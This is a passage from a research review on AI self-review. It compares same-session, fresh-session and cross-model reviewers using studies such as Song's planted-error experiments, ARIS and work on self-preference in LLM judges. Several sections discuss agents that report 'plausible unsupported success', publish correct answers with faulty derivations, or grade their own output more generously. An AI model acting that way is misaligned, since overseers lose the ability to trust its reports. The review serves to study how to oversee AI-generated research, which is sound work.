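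The markers themselves also measurably change the model's internal states. Tsui computed the average difference between these states in the two conditions and subtracted it while the model was processing an error in its own turn. Llama-3.1-8B then solved 25.8% of the word problems instead of 1.9%, still well short of the 65.2% it reached when the error came from the user. A random change of the same size made no difference. "Wait" barely moves the internal state in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

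Tsui does not ask the model to check anything, whereas an automated research system asks for a review, and that request may work much as "Wait" does. The 64.5% is therefore not the share of errors that a same-session reviewer would miss. Tsui also warns that the size of this figure depends on the use of planted errors.

The results were very different for errors that models had made themselves. Tsui took mistakes that three small models had left uncorrected in their own answers and put them in the user's message, which is roughly how a fresh session presents a draft. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on what they could have caught, since explicitly asking them to look for errors might have turned up more. The samples were also small, with 76 to 274 errors each.

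### A theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a disturbance to the model's internal state and follow it from step to step with the product

$$F_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} J_t,$$

where the matrix $J_t$ describes how the state at step $t$ responds to a small change in the state before it. Let $\rho$ be the spectral radius of $F_T$, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If $\rho$ is below 1, repeated application shrinks the disturbance; if it is above 1, some disturbances grow. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when $\rho \ge 1$, because an error that persists also distorts the judgement needed to notice it. They report values of 1.31 and 1.22 for two conventionally trained models with a large blind spot, and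 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models with a small one.

The pattern is suggestive, but the argument behind it is weak. The proof treats the model's own error as a disturbance and the user's error as ordinary text, yet in Tsui's tests the experimenter inserted both as text. More seriously, in their account of "Wait", Petrova and Vejsiu state that a word triggers correction if its effect $\kappa$ exceeds $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$, but they derive the opposite inequality. At $\rho \ge 1$ the threshold is zero or negative, which they concede makes it vacuous. They reproduce Tsui's 89.3% by setting $\rho$ to 0.95, but under their own theorem there is no blind spot to remove at that value. Tsui's explanation from training data has better support, because the fine-tuning experiment tested it directly.

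### Reasoning models

Reasoning models have little of this blind spot, and some correct an error more often when it is in their own turn than when it is in the user's message. In Tsui's tests, a Llama-70B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning solved 91.6% of the word problems with the error in its own turn and 88.9% with the error in the user's message. Qwen3-14B can run with or without extended reasoning on the same weights. With errors planted in its own turn, it averaged 84.3% with reasoning and 11.7% without.

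A model can reach the right answer without correcting the errors in its written working. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes planting errors in the working of several reasoning models. On school word problems, the DeepSeek-R1 models explicitly corrected fewer than 6% of the errors, but in 55% to 78% of cases they gave the right final answer without correcting the error. Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected itself in 42.7% of cases on the same kind of problem and 81.9% on a harder set. Because a research paper includes the working, an agent that behaves like the DeepSeek-R1 models could publish a correct result with a faulty derivation.

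These models also do badly on mistakes of their own. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, most often began with "Wait" when Tsui planted an error in its turn, doing so in 72.5% of cases on the word problems. But when it judged flawed puzzle solutions in *RiddleBench* (2025), it flagged 44.1% of another model's and only 17.3% of its own. *RiddleBench* attributes the gap to self-confirmation bias. However, the two sets contain different errors, and QwQ's own solutions contain the ones it is prone to make, so a misconception in the weights would produce the same gap.

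More capable models may not be better at correcting their own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-3.5, corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. It proposes that stronger models make fewer shallow errors, and that the deeper errors that remain are harder to correct. This hypothesis is based on only a handful of models, but it would fit the finding by Kim and colleagues that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong.

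### Thirty artifacts and four ways to review them

Song ran the most direct test of a fresh session. Claude Opus 4.6 first produced 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, Song then had the model plant 150 errors, five in each artifact: a factual error, an internal contradiction, a problem that would appear only in real use, a passage that readers could misunderstand and an omission. One error made a function for counting business days treat Saturday as a working day, and another made a script credit OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created.

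The same model then reviewed each artifact under four conditions, three times each, for 360 reviews:

- In **same-session review**, the model checked the work in the conversation that had produced it.
- In **repeated same-session review**, it then received a second request, to look again and concentrate on parts it had not mentioned.
- In **sub-agent review**, a new session received the original request along with the artifact.
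- In **fresh-session review**, which Song calls cross-context review, a new session received only the artifact.

A program matched the reported findings to the planted errors by line number, shared keywords and error type.

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, claimed that fresh-session review beat all three alternatives. It compared them on the first run alone, where the advantage over a single same-session review was significant (p = 0.008), and it stated that the same ranking held in all three runs. In fact, fresh-session review had come first only in the first run. Song corrected the claim in a second version, and in October 2026 published the recomputed figures again in *When Does a Second Model Help?*

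| Review | Findings per review | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in runs 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, once | 5.6 | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 25.7%, 28.6%, excluded |
| Same session, repeated | 5.5 | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 18.7%, 22.5%, 23.9% |
| Sub-agent, with the request | 4.3 | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 23.8%, 20.8%, 26.9% |
| Fresh session, artifact only | 4.5 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 37.2%, 25.0%, 23.7% |

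A fresh session scored 28.6%, against 27.1% for a single review in the original conversation, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). The fresh session found fewer of the planted errors and scored higher only because it raised fewer false alarms. It caught more of the critical errors (40% against 32%) but fewer of the major and minor ones, and Song did not test those differences for significance.

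Whether the fresh session's advantage is statistically significant depends on an excluded run. While auditing the records, Song found that 92% of the finding descriptions in the third same-session run appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Nobody could confirm that a model had produced them as review output, so Song dropped the run. Its F1 was 19.4%, and including it lowers the same-session average to 24.5% and makes the fresh session's advantage significant (p = 0.043). According to Song, the exclusion rule came from the audit and was in place before the full recomputation. The decision seems right, but the other same-model records also lack raw model output, and Song describes them as unverified rather than clean.

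Even a significant result would be hard to interpret, because the fresh-session reviewer both worked in a new session and lacked the original request. The sub-agent condition helps separate these two changes, since it uses a new session but keeps the request. It scored 23.8%, below the same-session review's 27.1%, so a new session did not help when the request stayed. Withholding the request as well raised the score from 23.8% to 28.6%, a difference that just misses significance (p = 0.057). The reviews also differed in language, since the same-session reviews were in Korean and many fresh-session reviews were in English. The matching program compared keywords with Korean descriptions, so it may have scored the English reviews too low.

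The design may also understate the benefit of a fresh session. The model planted the errors in separate sessions, so the original conversation presumably contained no arguments for them. A same-session reviewer therefore had nothing to defend, unlike an agent that has spent an hour justifying a bad baseline.

The three Song papers used here are single-author preprints that, as Song says, have not been peer-reviewed. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the artifacts, the planted errors and the same-model reviews, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote the analysis scripts. Song deserves credit for the audit and for withdrawing claims that failed it.

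Song put the first version of the paper through fresh-session review before publication. One new session found 15 errors, including two contradictions between the abstract and the tables. A later session, told to check the references, found invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 entries. But the published paper still contained the false claim about the three runs, and it credited Tsui with two figures that do not appear in Tsui's paper. The audit that caught the false claim had access to the session records.

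### Asking for another round

The clearest finding in the 30-artifact experiment is that a second review in the same conversation does worse than a review in a fresh session, with an F1 of 21.7% against 28.6% (p = 0.004), although the two were level in the third run. The prompt for the second review told the model to concentrate on what it had not mentioned before, and recall was lower than for a single review. This suggests that the score counts only the second review's findings, in which case part of the drop comes from steering the model away from errors it had already found.

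Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested whether further rounds help when every step has its own session. A fresh reviewer reads the artifact and writes questions. A new session acts as the author and answers them, seeing only the artifact and the questions. Another new session then reviews the artifact again, with access to the questions and answers. Compared with a single fresh review of the same 30 artifacts, this found more real errors per artifact (3.03, up from 2.64) but also 62% more false positives (8.47, up from 5.23). Recall rose from 0.529 to 0.607, precision fell from 0.297 to 0.204, and F1 fell from 0.376 to 0.303. Song's October paper says this experiment showed no gain in recall, which the experiment's own figures contradict.

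The second round found no new real error in half of the artifacts, but the reviewer still reported findings when there was little left to find. On one piece of code, it reported three real errors in the first round and seven new findings in the second. One of the seven was real, and the rest included style suggestions and hypothetical edge cases. In a pilot, reviewers also began criticising the author's answers. Song told them not to, but this reduced false positives only from 11.4 to 10.5 per artifact.

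Pooling the findings of two independent reviews did worst, with an F1 of 0.263. The scoring exaggerates this because when both reviews find the same real error, the duplicate counts against precision. With duplicates left out, precision still falls from about 0.34 for one review to 0.24 for two pooled, so extra false alarms account for much of the loss. Keeping only the findings that at least two of three fresh reviews agreed on gave an F1 of 0.393, slightly above the 0.376 for one review.

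These scores are not comparable with those of the first experiment. Song attributes the higher baseline, 0.376 compared with 0.286, to a better matching program. But the fresh reviewer also reported 9.3 findings per artifact, up from 4.5, and a new matching program would not increase that number. The reviews must have changed, perhaps because the second experiment gave the reviewer a different prompt or ran it through a different tool.

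False positives do damage in a research system because the research agent acts on them. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science problems, five models without extended reasoning reviewed and revised their own answers, making 342 worse and 233 better. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had found a problem that wasn't there. Unlike Song's experiment, the systems described earlier revise the work between rounds, so their later rounds might also catch errors that a revision had introduced. A limit on the number of rounds, like the default of four in ARIS, still looks sensible.

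### How much stays in the weights

Even when a model knows how to correct an error, whether it does so can depend heavily on where the error appears in the conversation. Older chat models failed to correct, in their own turns, about two-thirds of the errors they would have corrected for a user. This part of the problem is the easiest to fix, since training on reasoning removes most of it, as does adding a single word. When Claude Opus 4.6 was explicitly asked for a review, the remaining advantage of a fresh session was 1.5 points of F1, which Song could not distinguish from chance, though thirty artifacts are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

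A model's failure to catch its own mistakes appears to come mostly from its weights rather than from the conversation. Tsui's small models still missed about nine in ten of their own errors when these were presented as someone else's. Song's data suggest the same. Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of planted errors that both found divided by the number that either found. Two fresh-session reviews overlapped by 52.2%, and a fresh-session and a same-session review by 59.9%. If the conversation had kept the model from seeing particular errors, a new session should have changed which ones it found, but the errors it found did not noticeably change.

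These results can't be combined into a single percentage, because they come from different models and mostly from planted errors, which behave more like slips than misconceptions. A better test would use mistakes that a research agent had made and argued for, and would show the original request to both reviewers. Until someone runs that test, a fresh session is worth having because it uses only about a tenth of the tokens of the original conversation, by Song's estimate. A system that reports a fresh-session review should still count it as the same reviewer reading without the history.

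## Giving the review to a different model

A model from another developer has different weights, and the weights seem to cause most of the errors that a model misses in its own work. It was trained on somewhat different data and should have different misconceptions, so it might notice errors that the research agent's model can't. But models from different developers still tend to fail on the same questions, and the other model may be worse at reviewing.

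### ARIS and the argument for another model family

ARIS, the open-source research system described earlier, takes the case for outside review furthest. Yang and colleagues assume that any long task performed by a single agent is unreliable. They worry less about runs that visibly break than about "plausible unsupported success", where a result looks fine but its evidence is incomplete or misreported. They argue that a reviewer from the same model family as the agent that produced the result is likely to find it plausible too, so ARIS pairs Claude with GPT by default. Users can connect Gemini, DeepSeek and other models instead.

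In ARIS, the research agent can run new experiments before revising the draft if the reviewer asks for more evidence. It must try at least two different remedies before marking a complaint as unresolved, and if both fail, a third model can diagnose the problem. GPT reviewers that run through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, always use the "extra high" reasoning setting, even if the user chose a lower effort for the rest of the run. The reviewer may therefore differ from the research agent in reasoning effort as well as in its weights.

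Yang and colleagues also compare eight systems by their policy on model families. A system can require the author and reviewer to come from different families, separate them by default, offer separation as an option, or have no policy. ARIS separates them by default, and the other seven, including Agent Laboratory and both versions of the AI Scientist, have no policy. A system with no policy can still mix models, as the 2024 AI Scientist did. The comparison dates from April 2026, and some newer systems use models from different developers.

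Yang and colleagues argue partly by analogy with bandit problems, in which a gambler learns which of several slot machines pays best. They liken self-review to machines that pay out at fixed odds, and cross-model review to machines whose payouts an opponent sets, which are harder to game. They later call this a design analogy, not a formal result. The analogy supports giving the reviewer a hostile role more than it supports using a second model family, because a same-model reviewer can also be told to attack the work.

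ARIS's own evidence is one overnight run on one paper. Over about eight hours and four rounds of review, the system launched more than 20 experiments, dropped claims that its evidence did not support, and raised its internal score from 5.0 to 7.5 out of 10. Nobody ran the same paper with a same-model reviewer, and Yang and colleagues say the run is not causal evidence for cross-family review. They leave the controlled comparison to future work.

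### Three outside reviewers on the thirty artifacts

Song ran such a comparison on the 30 artifacts by Claude Opus 4.6 from the fresh-session experiment. The outside reviewers were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper, lightweight model. Each reviewed every artifact three times with the original request and three times without it. Song excluded 14 of the 540 sessions because they crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output.

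| Reviewer | Sees the original request? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | No | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |

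GPT-5.4 scored highest, but its lead of 3.7 points over a fresh session of the author's own model was not statistically significant (p = 1.00 after correction for nine comparisons). Song points out that this does not mean the two are equal. The F1 scores also do not show that GPT-5.4 found almost 40% of the planted errors, against Claude's 27%, but raised more false alarms. Some of those alarms may have been correct, because the matching program counted every defect that Claude had not planted as a false positive, which penalizes thorough reviewers.

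The lightweight reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the author's own model. It scored 24.0% with the request and 27.0% without it, while Claude scored 27.1% when it reviewed its work in the original conversation. GPT-5.4 and Flash, neither of which comes from Claude's developer, were 8.3 points apart, more than twice the gap between GPT-5.4 and the fresh Claude session. This suggests that the reviewer's ability matters more than whether it comes from another developer. The comparison is shaky, though, with a p-value of 0.020 before any correction and 0.071 if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing.

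The type of artifact seemed to matter too. On code, Claude reviewing in a fresh session had an F1 of 40.7%, higher than any outside reviewer's. On technical tutorials, all six conditions with an outside reviewer (30.1% to 42.1%) beat all four in which Claude reviewed its own work (17.4% to 24.5%). Song conjectures that a model understands its own programming patterns better, while a different model brings fresh expectations about consistency and completeness. There were only ten artifacts of each type, and Song did not test these differences for significance, so they are only tentative grounds for a research system to have the same model review its code and a different model review its manuscript.

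By a keyword count that nobody checked by hand, 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false positives came from gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool Claude had mentioned did not exist. The same could happen in research, where a reviewer with older training data might wrongly claim that a recent dataset in a paper was made up.

The experiment may understate the value of a different model, because planted errors behave more like slips than misconceptions, and a different model should help most with misconceptions. It may also overstate that value. GPT-5.4 ran inside a coding agent that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was, so GPT-5.4 may have been able to read the answer files. None of its findings mentions them, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out access.

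### What a second review adds

Two reviewers with similar scores can still be useful together if they find different errors. In the first run, Claude's fresh session found 56 of the 150 planted errors, and GPT-5.4, reading only the artifact, found 64. Together they found 85 (56.7%), which was 29 more than Claude's session found alone. Both reviewers found 35 of those 85, an overlap of 41.2%. Two fresh Claude sessions together found 64 errors (42.7%), which was 8 more than the first session found alone. The difference between the two pairs was significant (p = 0.006 after correction).

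Much of this gain may come from having a reviewer that catches more errors, rather than from the change of model itself. On the 29 artifacts where every session had worked, two GPT-5.4 reviews with no Claude review found 76 of 145 errors, against 82 for the mixed pair, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.184). Adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the mixed pair's total only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

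The mixed pair also found fewer errors than two independent reviewers would have. If the misses of Claude and GPT-5.4 had been unrelated, the pair would have missed 150 × (94/150) × (86/150) ≈ 54 errors instead of 65. The covariance term from the earlier formula is smaller for a mixed pair than for two copies of one model, but it is still positive.

The apparent size of the advantage also depends on which runs are paired. Claude's three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline figure uses the best of them. Across all combinations, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, while pairs of Claude sessions found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The mixed pairs always found more, but Song made the comparison after collecting the data, and reusing three runs in several combinations is not a replication.

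Averaged over all runs, two fresh Claude sessions overlapped by 52.2%, Claude and GPT-5.4 by 46.1%, and Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 36.5%. Flash's figure is low partly because Flash found so little, so low overlap alone doesn't make a model a good second reviewer. In a separate audit of two C libraries, three frontier models took the roles of attacker, defender and architect. Findings overlapped by 0.228 on average between roles on the same model and by 0.152 between models in the same role. Changing the role prompt therefore changed what a model reported, though somewhat less than changing the model did. Nobody confirmed that the reported vulnerabilities were real.

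Song also tried the comparison on ReaLMistake, a public dataset of naturally occurring language-model errors. It had 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B, 649 of them wrong. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by Claude 3 Opus changed recall by 0.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2. Mixing raised both recall and the false-positive rate on GPT-4's responses and lowered both on Llama's, as would happen if Claude differed from the reviewer it replaced only in how readily it objected. An outside reviewer should help most with errors the models made themselves, but the comparison found no detectable benefit. The models date from early 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

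### Claude and GPT in both roles

All of Song's artifacts came from one author model. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used two, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model wrote programs for 116 medium and hard contest problems, then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run anything. It returned a complete program, either the unchanged draft or a corrected version, and hidden tests checked whether it worked. A fix is a failing draft that passes after review, and a regression is a working draft that then fails.

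| Author | Reviewer | Fixes (of failing drafts) | Regressions (of working drafts) | Pass rate before and after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6%, 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6%, 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4%, 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4%, 82.8% |

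Review by either model improved GPT-5.5's drafts (p = 0.001 for Claude and 0.022 for GPT-5.5, after correction), but GPT-5.5's review made Claude's drafts worse (p = 0.046). The two mixed pairings had 104 and 96 passes, a difference that was not significant after correction (p = 0.144), so the study doesn't establish that either order works better as a complete workflow.

The direction matters mainly because of how good the draft already is. Let $p$ be the share of drafts that work before review, $f$ the share of failing drafts that the reviewer fixes, and $b$ the share of working drafts that it breaks. The pass rate after review is

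$$p(1-b) + (1-p)f,$$

which is higher than $p$ only if

$$\frac{f}{b} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For GPT-5.5's drafts the right-hand side is 83/33 ≈ 2.5. For Claude's it is 106/10 = 10.6, so a reviewer of Claude's drafts has to fix failing programs at more than ten times the rate at which it breaks working ones to avoid doing net harm. GPT-5.5 reviewing itself had a ratio of about 8.8, which is well above the threshold for its own drafts but below the one for Claude's. At the same rates it would have fixed about 6 of Claude's drafts and broken about 8, because only 10 of them failed and 106 worked.

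GPT-5.5 did worse than that on Claude's drafts, fixing 3 and breaking 13. It probably fixed so few because the problems were hard, since Claude also fixed only 3 of the 10. The regressions are harder to explain. Xiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 tends to discard a draft's structure and start over, while Claude repairs one part and keeps the rest. In one case GPT-5.5 did replace a working sorted-list solution with a heap-based one that failed. But their example of Claude making a limited repair appears in their own list of cases as GPT-5.5 reviewing its own draft, and they did not count how often either model rewrote a program.

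The prompt may have made this worse, because it requires the reviewer to output a program every time and has no step for deciding whether the draft needs changing. A Claude author with a GPT reviewer, one of ARIS's default pairings, did worst in this experiment, but that result may not apply to ARIS itself. In ARIS, the reviewer returns complaints and the research agent decides how to act on them, so a mistaken complaint need not destroy working code.

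Some of the fixes may also have had little to do with reasoning. In one, the evaluator could not read a GPT-5.5 program until Claude removed the formatting marks around it. Xiang and colleagues did not sort all 26 of Claude's fixes by type, so it is unclear how many were like this.

Claude working alone passed 91.4% of the problems at about $0.23 each, and no pairing did better. GPT-5.5 with a Claude reviewer reached 89.7% at $0.44, so on these problems Claude would have been more useful as the author than as the reviewer.

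### A critic in biological data analysis

Contest programs have a definite right answer, but research analysis often doesn't. For *HeurekaBench*, a benchmark closer to research analysis, Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026) built 50 open-ended questions from published single-cell biology studies, each with a dataset for an agent to analyse. They ran the agent Biomni on two open-weight models, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 against the published findings. They then added a critic, either right after the agent drafted its plan or just before it submitted an answer.

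With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the critic at the end raised the average score over three runs from 2.08 to 2.40. With Qwen3-235B-Thinking, it lowered the score from 1.85 to 1.73. Criticising the plan lowered both models' scores, to 1.92 and 1.56 respectively. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 22%, which matches a single GPT-OSS run (2.04 to 2.49), but the improvement in the three-run average is 15%.

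Panigrahi and colleagues found that the end critic helped weak answers most. On GPT-OSS's 30 lowest-scoring questions, the average rose by about 0.6 points. Some of that gain would appear in any repeat of the experiment, because questions that score badly on one run tend to score better on the next. Qwen's low scores rose and its high scores fell, which fits this pattern.

Panigrahi and colleagues isolate the effect of the critic's position, but they don't name the critic's model or test an alternative. Their results show that a critic can make research answers worse, but are not evidence for or against running the critic on a different model.

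### Separating skill from independence

Replacing the reviewer's model nearly always changes two things at once. The new reviewer doesn't share the author's weights, and it is also better or worse at reviewing. In Song's experiment GPT-5.4 also belonged to a later generation than the Gemini models. To see what an experiment has to do to pull these apart, suppose that author $a$'s drafts, after review by model $r$, get an average result of

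$$y_{ar} = \mu + \alpha_a + \beta_r + \delta\,[a = r],$$

where $\mu$ is a baseline, $\alpha_a$ depends on the quality of the author's drafts, $\beta_r$ is the reviewer's general skill, and the bracket equals 1 when author and reviewer are the same model and 0 otherwise. The case for cross-model review is that $\delta$ is negative.

Data from a single author model can't identify $\delta$, however much of it there is. GPT-5.4's advantage over Claude in reviewing Claude's drafts is $\beta_{\text{GPT}} - \beta_{\text{Claude}} - \delta$, so the same advantage could come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer or from its independence from the author. If every model instead reviews every model's drafts, each reviews its own once, and all review other models' drafts equally often. The $\alpha$ and $\beta$ terms then cancel, and $\delta$ is the average result of the same-model pairings minus the average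 of the cross-model pairings.

Xiang and colleagues ran the smallest version of this design. Their same-model pairings passed (106 + 98)/2 = 102 problems on average, and their cross-model pairings (96 + 104)/2 = 100. So $\delta$ is +2 problems out of 116, slightly in favour of same-model review, while Claude's advantage as a reviewer is 8 problems. The two-problem difference is too small to mean much, given that Claude's review of its own drafts changed the outcome on six. The additive model also fits poorly near the top of the scale, where Claude's drafts had little room to improve. Still, these results give no sign that using a different model as reviewer helped in itself, and Claude was the better reviewer of both models' drafts.

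Two models are not enough to isolate a same-model effect, however. They give only four author-reviewer pairings, and after accounting for differences between the authors and between the reviewers, only one independent comparison remains. A same-model effect therefore can't be separated from other effects of particular pairings, such as one model's tendency to mark down the other's coding style. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), two frontier models judged wrong programs that a weak test suite had accepted, including some they had written themselves, and the test for a same-author effect was inconclusive. Even the best judge did much worse on the frontier models' errors than on a weaker model's, so results from reviewing a weak author may be a poor guide to reviewing a strong one.

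With $M$ models there are $(M-1)^2$ such spare numbers, one of which is the same-model effect. Five models give 16, enough to see whether the same-model pairings stand out from the ordinary variation between pairings. Two of the five should come from one developer, to separate the effect of sharing a model from that of sharing a family, the distinction ARIS relies on. Every reviewer should see the same drafts and prompt and have the same tools and computing budget. The errors should be ones the authors made themselves, and people or tests should check the reviewers' findings, so that a reviewer gets credit for a real defect that nobody planted.

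Each pairing also needs repeated runs, because a single review is a noisy measure of a reviewer. Song's three Claude runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and they differ by more than most of the effects in this section. But repeated runs can't replace a larger set of tasks. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared code-review pipelines on 8 cases with 3 runs each. Two versions with identical first-round prompts found the planted defect in 15 and 20 of the 24 runs. The best result had p = 0.017 when Kwon treated the 24 runs as independent. But runs on the same case mostly had the same outcome, and p rose to 0.0625 when Kwon used the 8 cases as the unit of analysis. Kwon estimates that settling the question would take 12 to 25 cases, and that more runs of the same 8 would not be enough.

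The benchmark that Yang and colleagues plan for ARIS is a good start on this design. It would compare five conditions with matched computing budgets: self-critique by one model, two agents on that model, a cross-model pair, the same pair with roles reversed, and two agents on the second model. Three people who don't know which condition produced each review would rate the reviews of at least 12 paper drafts. But the benchmark includes only two models, and the outline doesn't mention repeated reviews.

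A larger version would not cost much to run. If five models each wrote 50 programs and every model reviewed each program three times, there would be 3,750 reviews. A review added $0.12 to $0.25 per problem in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, so the reviews would cost roughly $460 to $950. Reviewing whole research papers would cost more, and paying experts to check the findings would probably cost more than the models.

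## Whether a model grades its own writing more generously

A reviewer agent often returns a score along with its list of errors, and some research systems use that score to decide when a draft is finished. If a model gives its own paper a 6 out of 10 when the paper deserves a 5, self-preference is only one of at least three possible reasons.

### Three ways to reach the same high score

General leniency means the reviewer gives everyone high scores. A preference for machine-written style means it scores text higher when it reads like a language model's output, whichever model wrote it. Self-preference means it scores its own model's text above equally good text by others. Suppose models A and B and a person each write a paper that deserves a 5, and both models review all three papers.

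| What raises the score | Reviewer | A's paper | B's paper | The person's paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General leniency in A | A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| | B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Taste for machine style in both | A | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| | B | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Self-preference in both | A | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| | B | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Model A gives its own paper a 6 in all three cases. A pipeline in which A both writes and reviews produces only that score, which is not enough to tell which tendency is responsible.

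Real papers also differ in quality. Separating self-preference from quality and leniency takes the design already described for isolating a same-model effect, in which every model reviews every model's work. With two models it comes down to a double comparison,

$$(s_{AA} - s_{AB}) - (s_{BA} - s_{BB}),$$

where $s_{AB}$ is reviewer A's score for author B's paper. This is 0 in the first two cases in the table and 2 in the third, where each reviewer adds a point to its own paper.

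### The 2024 experiment on news summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets. Each article also came with a human summary. The researchers then showed each model its own summary and one from another source, without identifying where either came from. In separate prompts, they asked the model which summary was better and which one it had written. Models often favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the model's confidence over the two.

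GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. All three models preferred their own summaries, most strongly over the human ones. No person rated the quality of the summaries for this comparison, but the models' confidence scores allow a check much like the double comparison above. If two models agree about which summaries are better, their confidence in their own summaries should add up to 1, but for every pair of models it added up to more than 1.

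Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on examples from 500 articles until each recognised its own summaries more than 90% of the time. Across the fine-tuned versions, the better a model was at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. The researchers also labelled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. On one dataset, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary carried their own label, but on the other the swap made no clear difference. The researchers say the correlation does not by itself prove that recognition causes preference.

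### Poor judgement that looks like self-preference

A model that answers a hard question wrongly may also be bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. It will then often vote for its own wrong answer, but it might vote just as often for another model's. To separate this weakness from self-preference, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked only at questions where the judge's own answer was the worse one. They measured how likely the judge was to vote for that answer, then replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model and measured again. They counted as self-preference only how much more likely the judge was to vote for its own answer.

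On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of winning. After a correction for the model's uncertainty as a judge, 4.9 percentage points of self-preference remained. Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier experiments with this correction, including the one on news summaries, using 16 models and 9 datasets. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

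The remaining self-preference varied by model. On AlpacaEval, the Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion weights had none left, but the 7-, 14- and 32-billion versions kept 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points. That is only one series of models on one dataset. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports a similar pattern on tasks with checkable answers. Much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate because their answers were better, but stronger models were more biased towards their own wrong answers than weaker models were. This is worrying for a research system in which a strong model reviews its own flawed paper. The 2025 paper also found that writing out long reasoning before the verdict reduced the harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this after applying their correction.

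Human ratings offer another way to control for quality. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine models answer 596 prompts and score all the answers. Three trained raters also scored each answer. The paper's regression predicts a judge's score from the human score, the judge's general leniency, and whether the judge or a related model wrote the answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings predicted, and they also favoured models from their own developers. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than predicted.

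These effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. But Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that a gap of that size matters when comparing models as close as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also concede that if a judge likes a style it tends to write in, and the human raters don't, the method could mistake that taste for self-preference.

### Familiar wording

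A model's preference for machine-style text and its preference for its own text may have the same cause. Several earlier experiments found that models rate text higher when they assign it a higher probability. A model usually assigns high probability to its own output, and it should assign fairly high probability to the output of a closely related model too.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured this in four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Models from each family judged pairs of answers from all four families, but no model judged its own text. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 when the judge read an answer from its own family and −1.38 when it read one from another family, so tokens in its own family's answers were about twice as probable.

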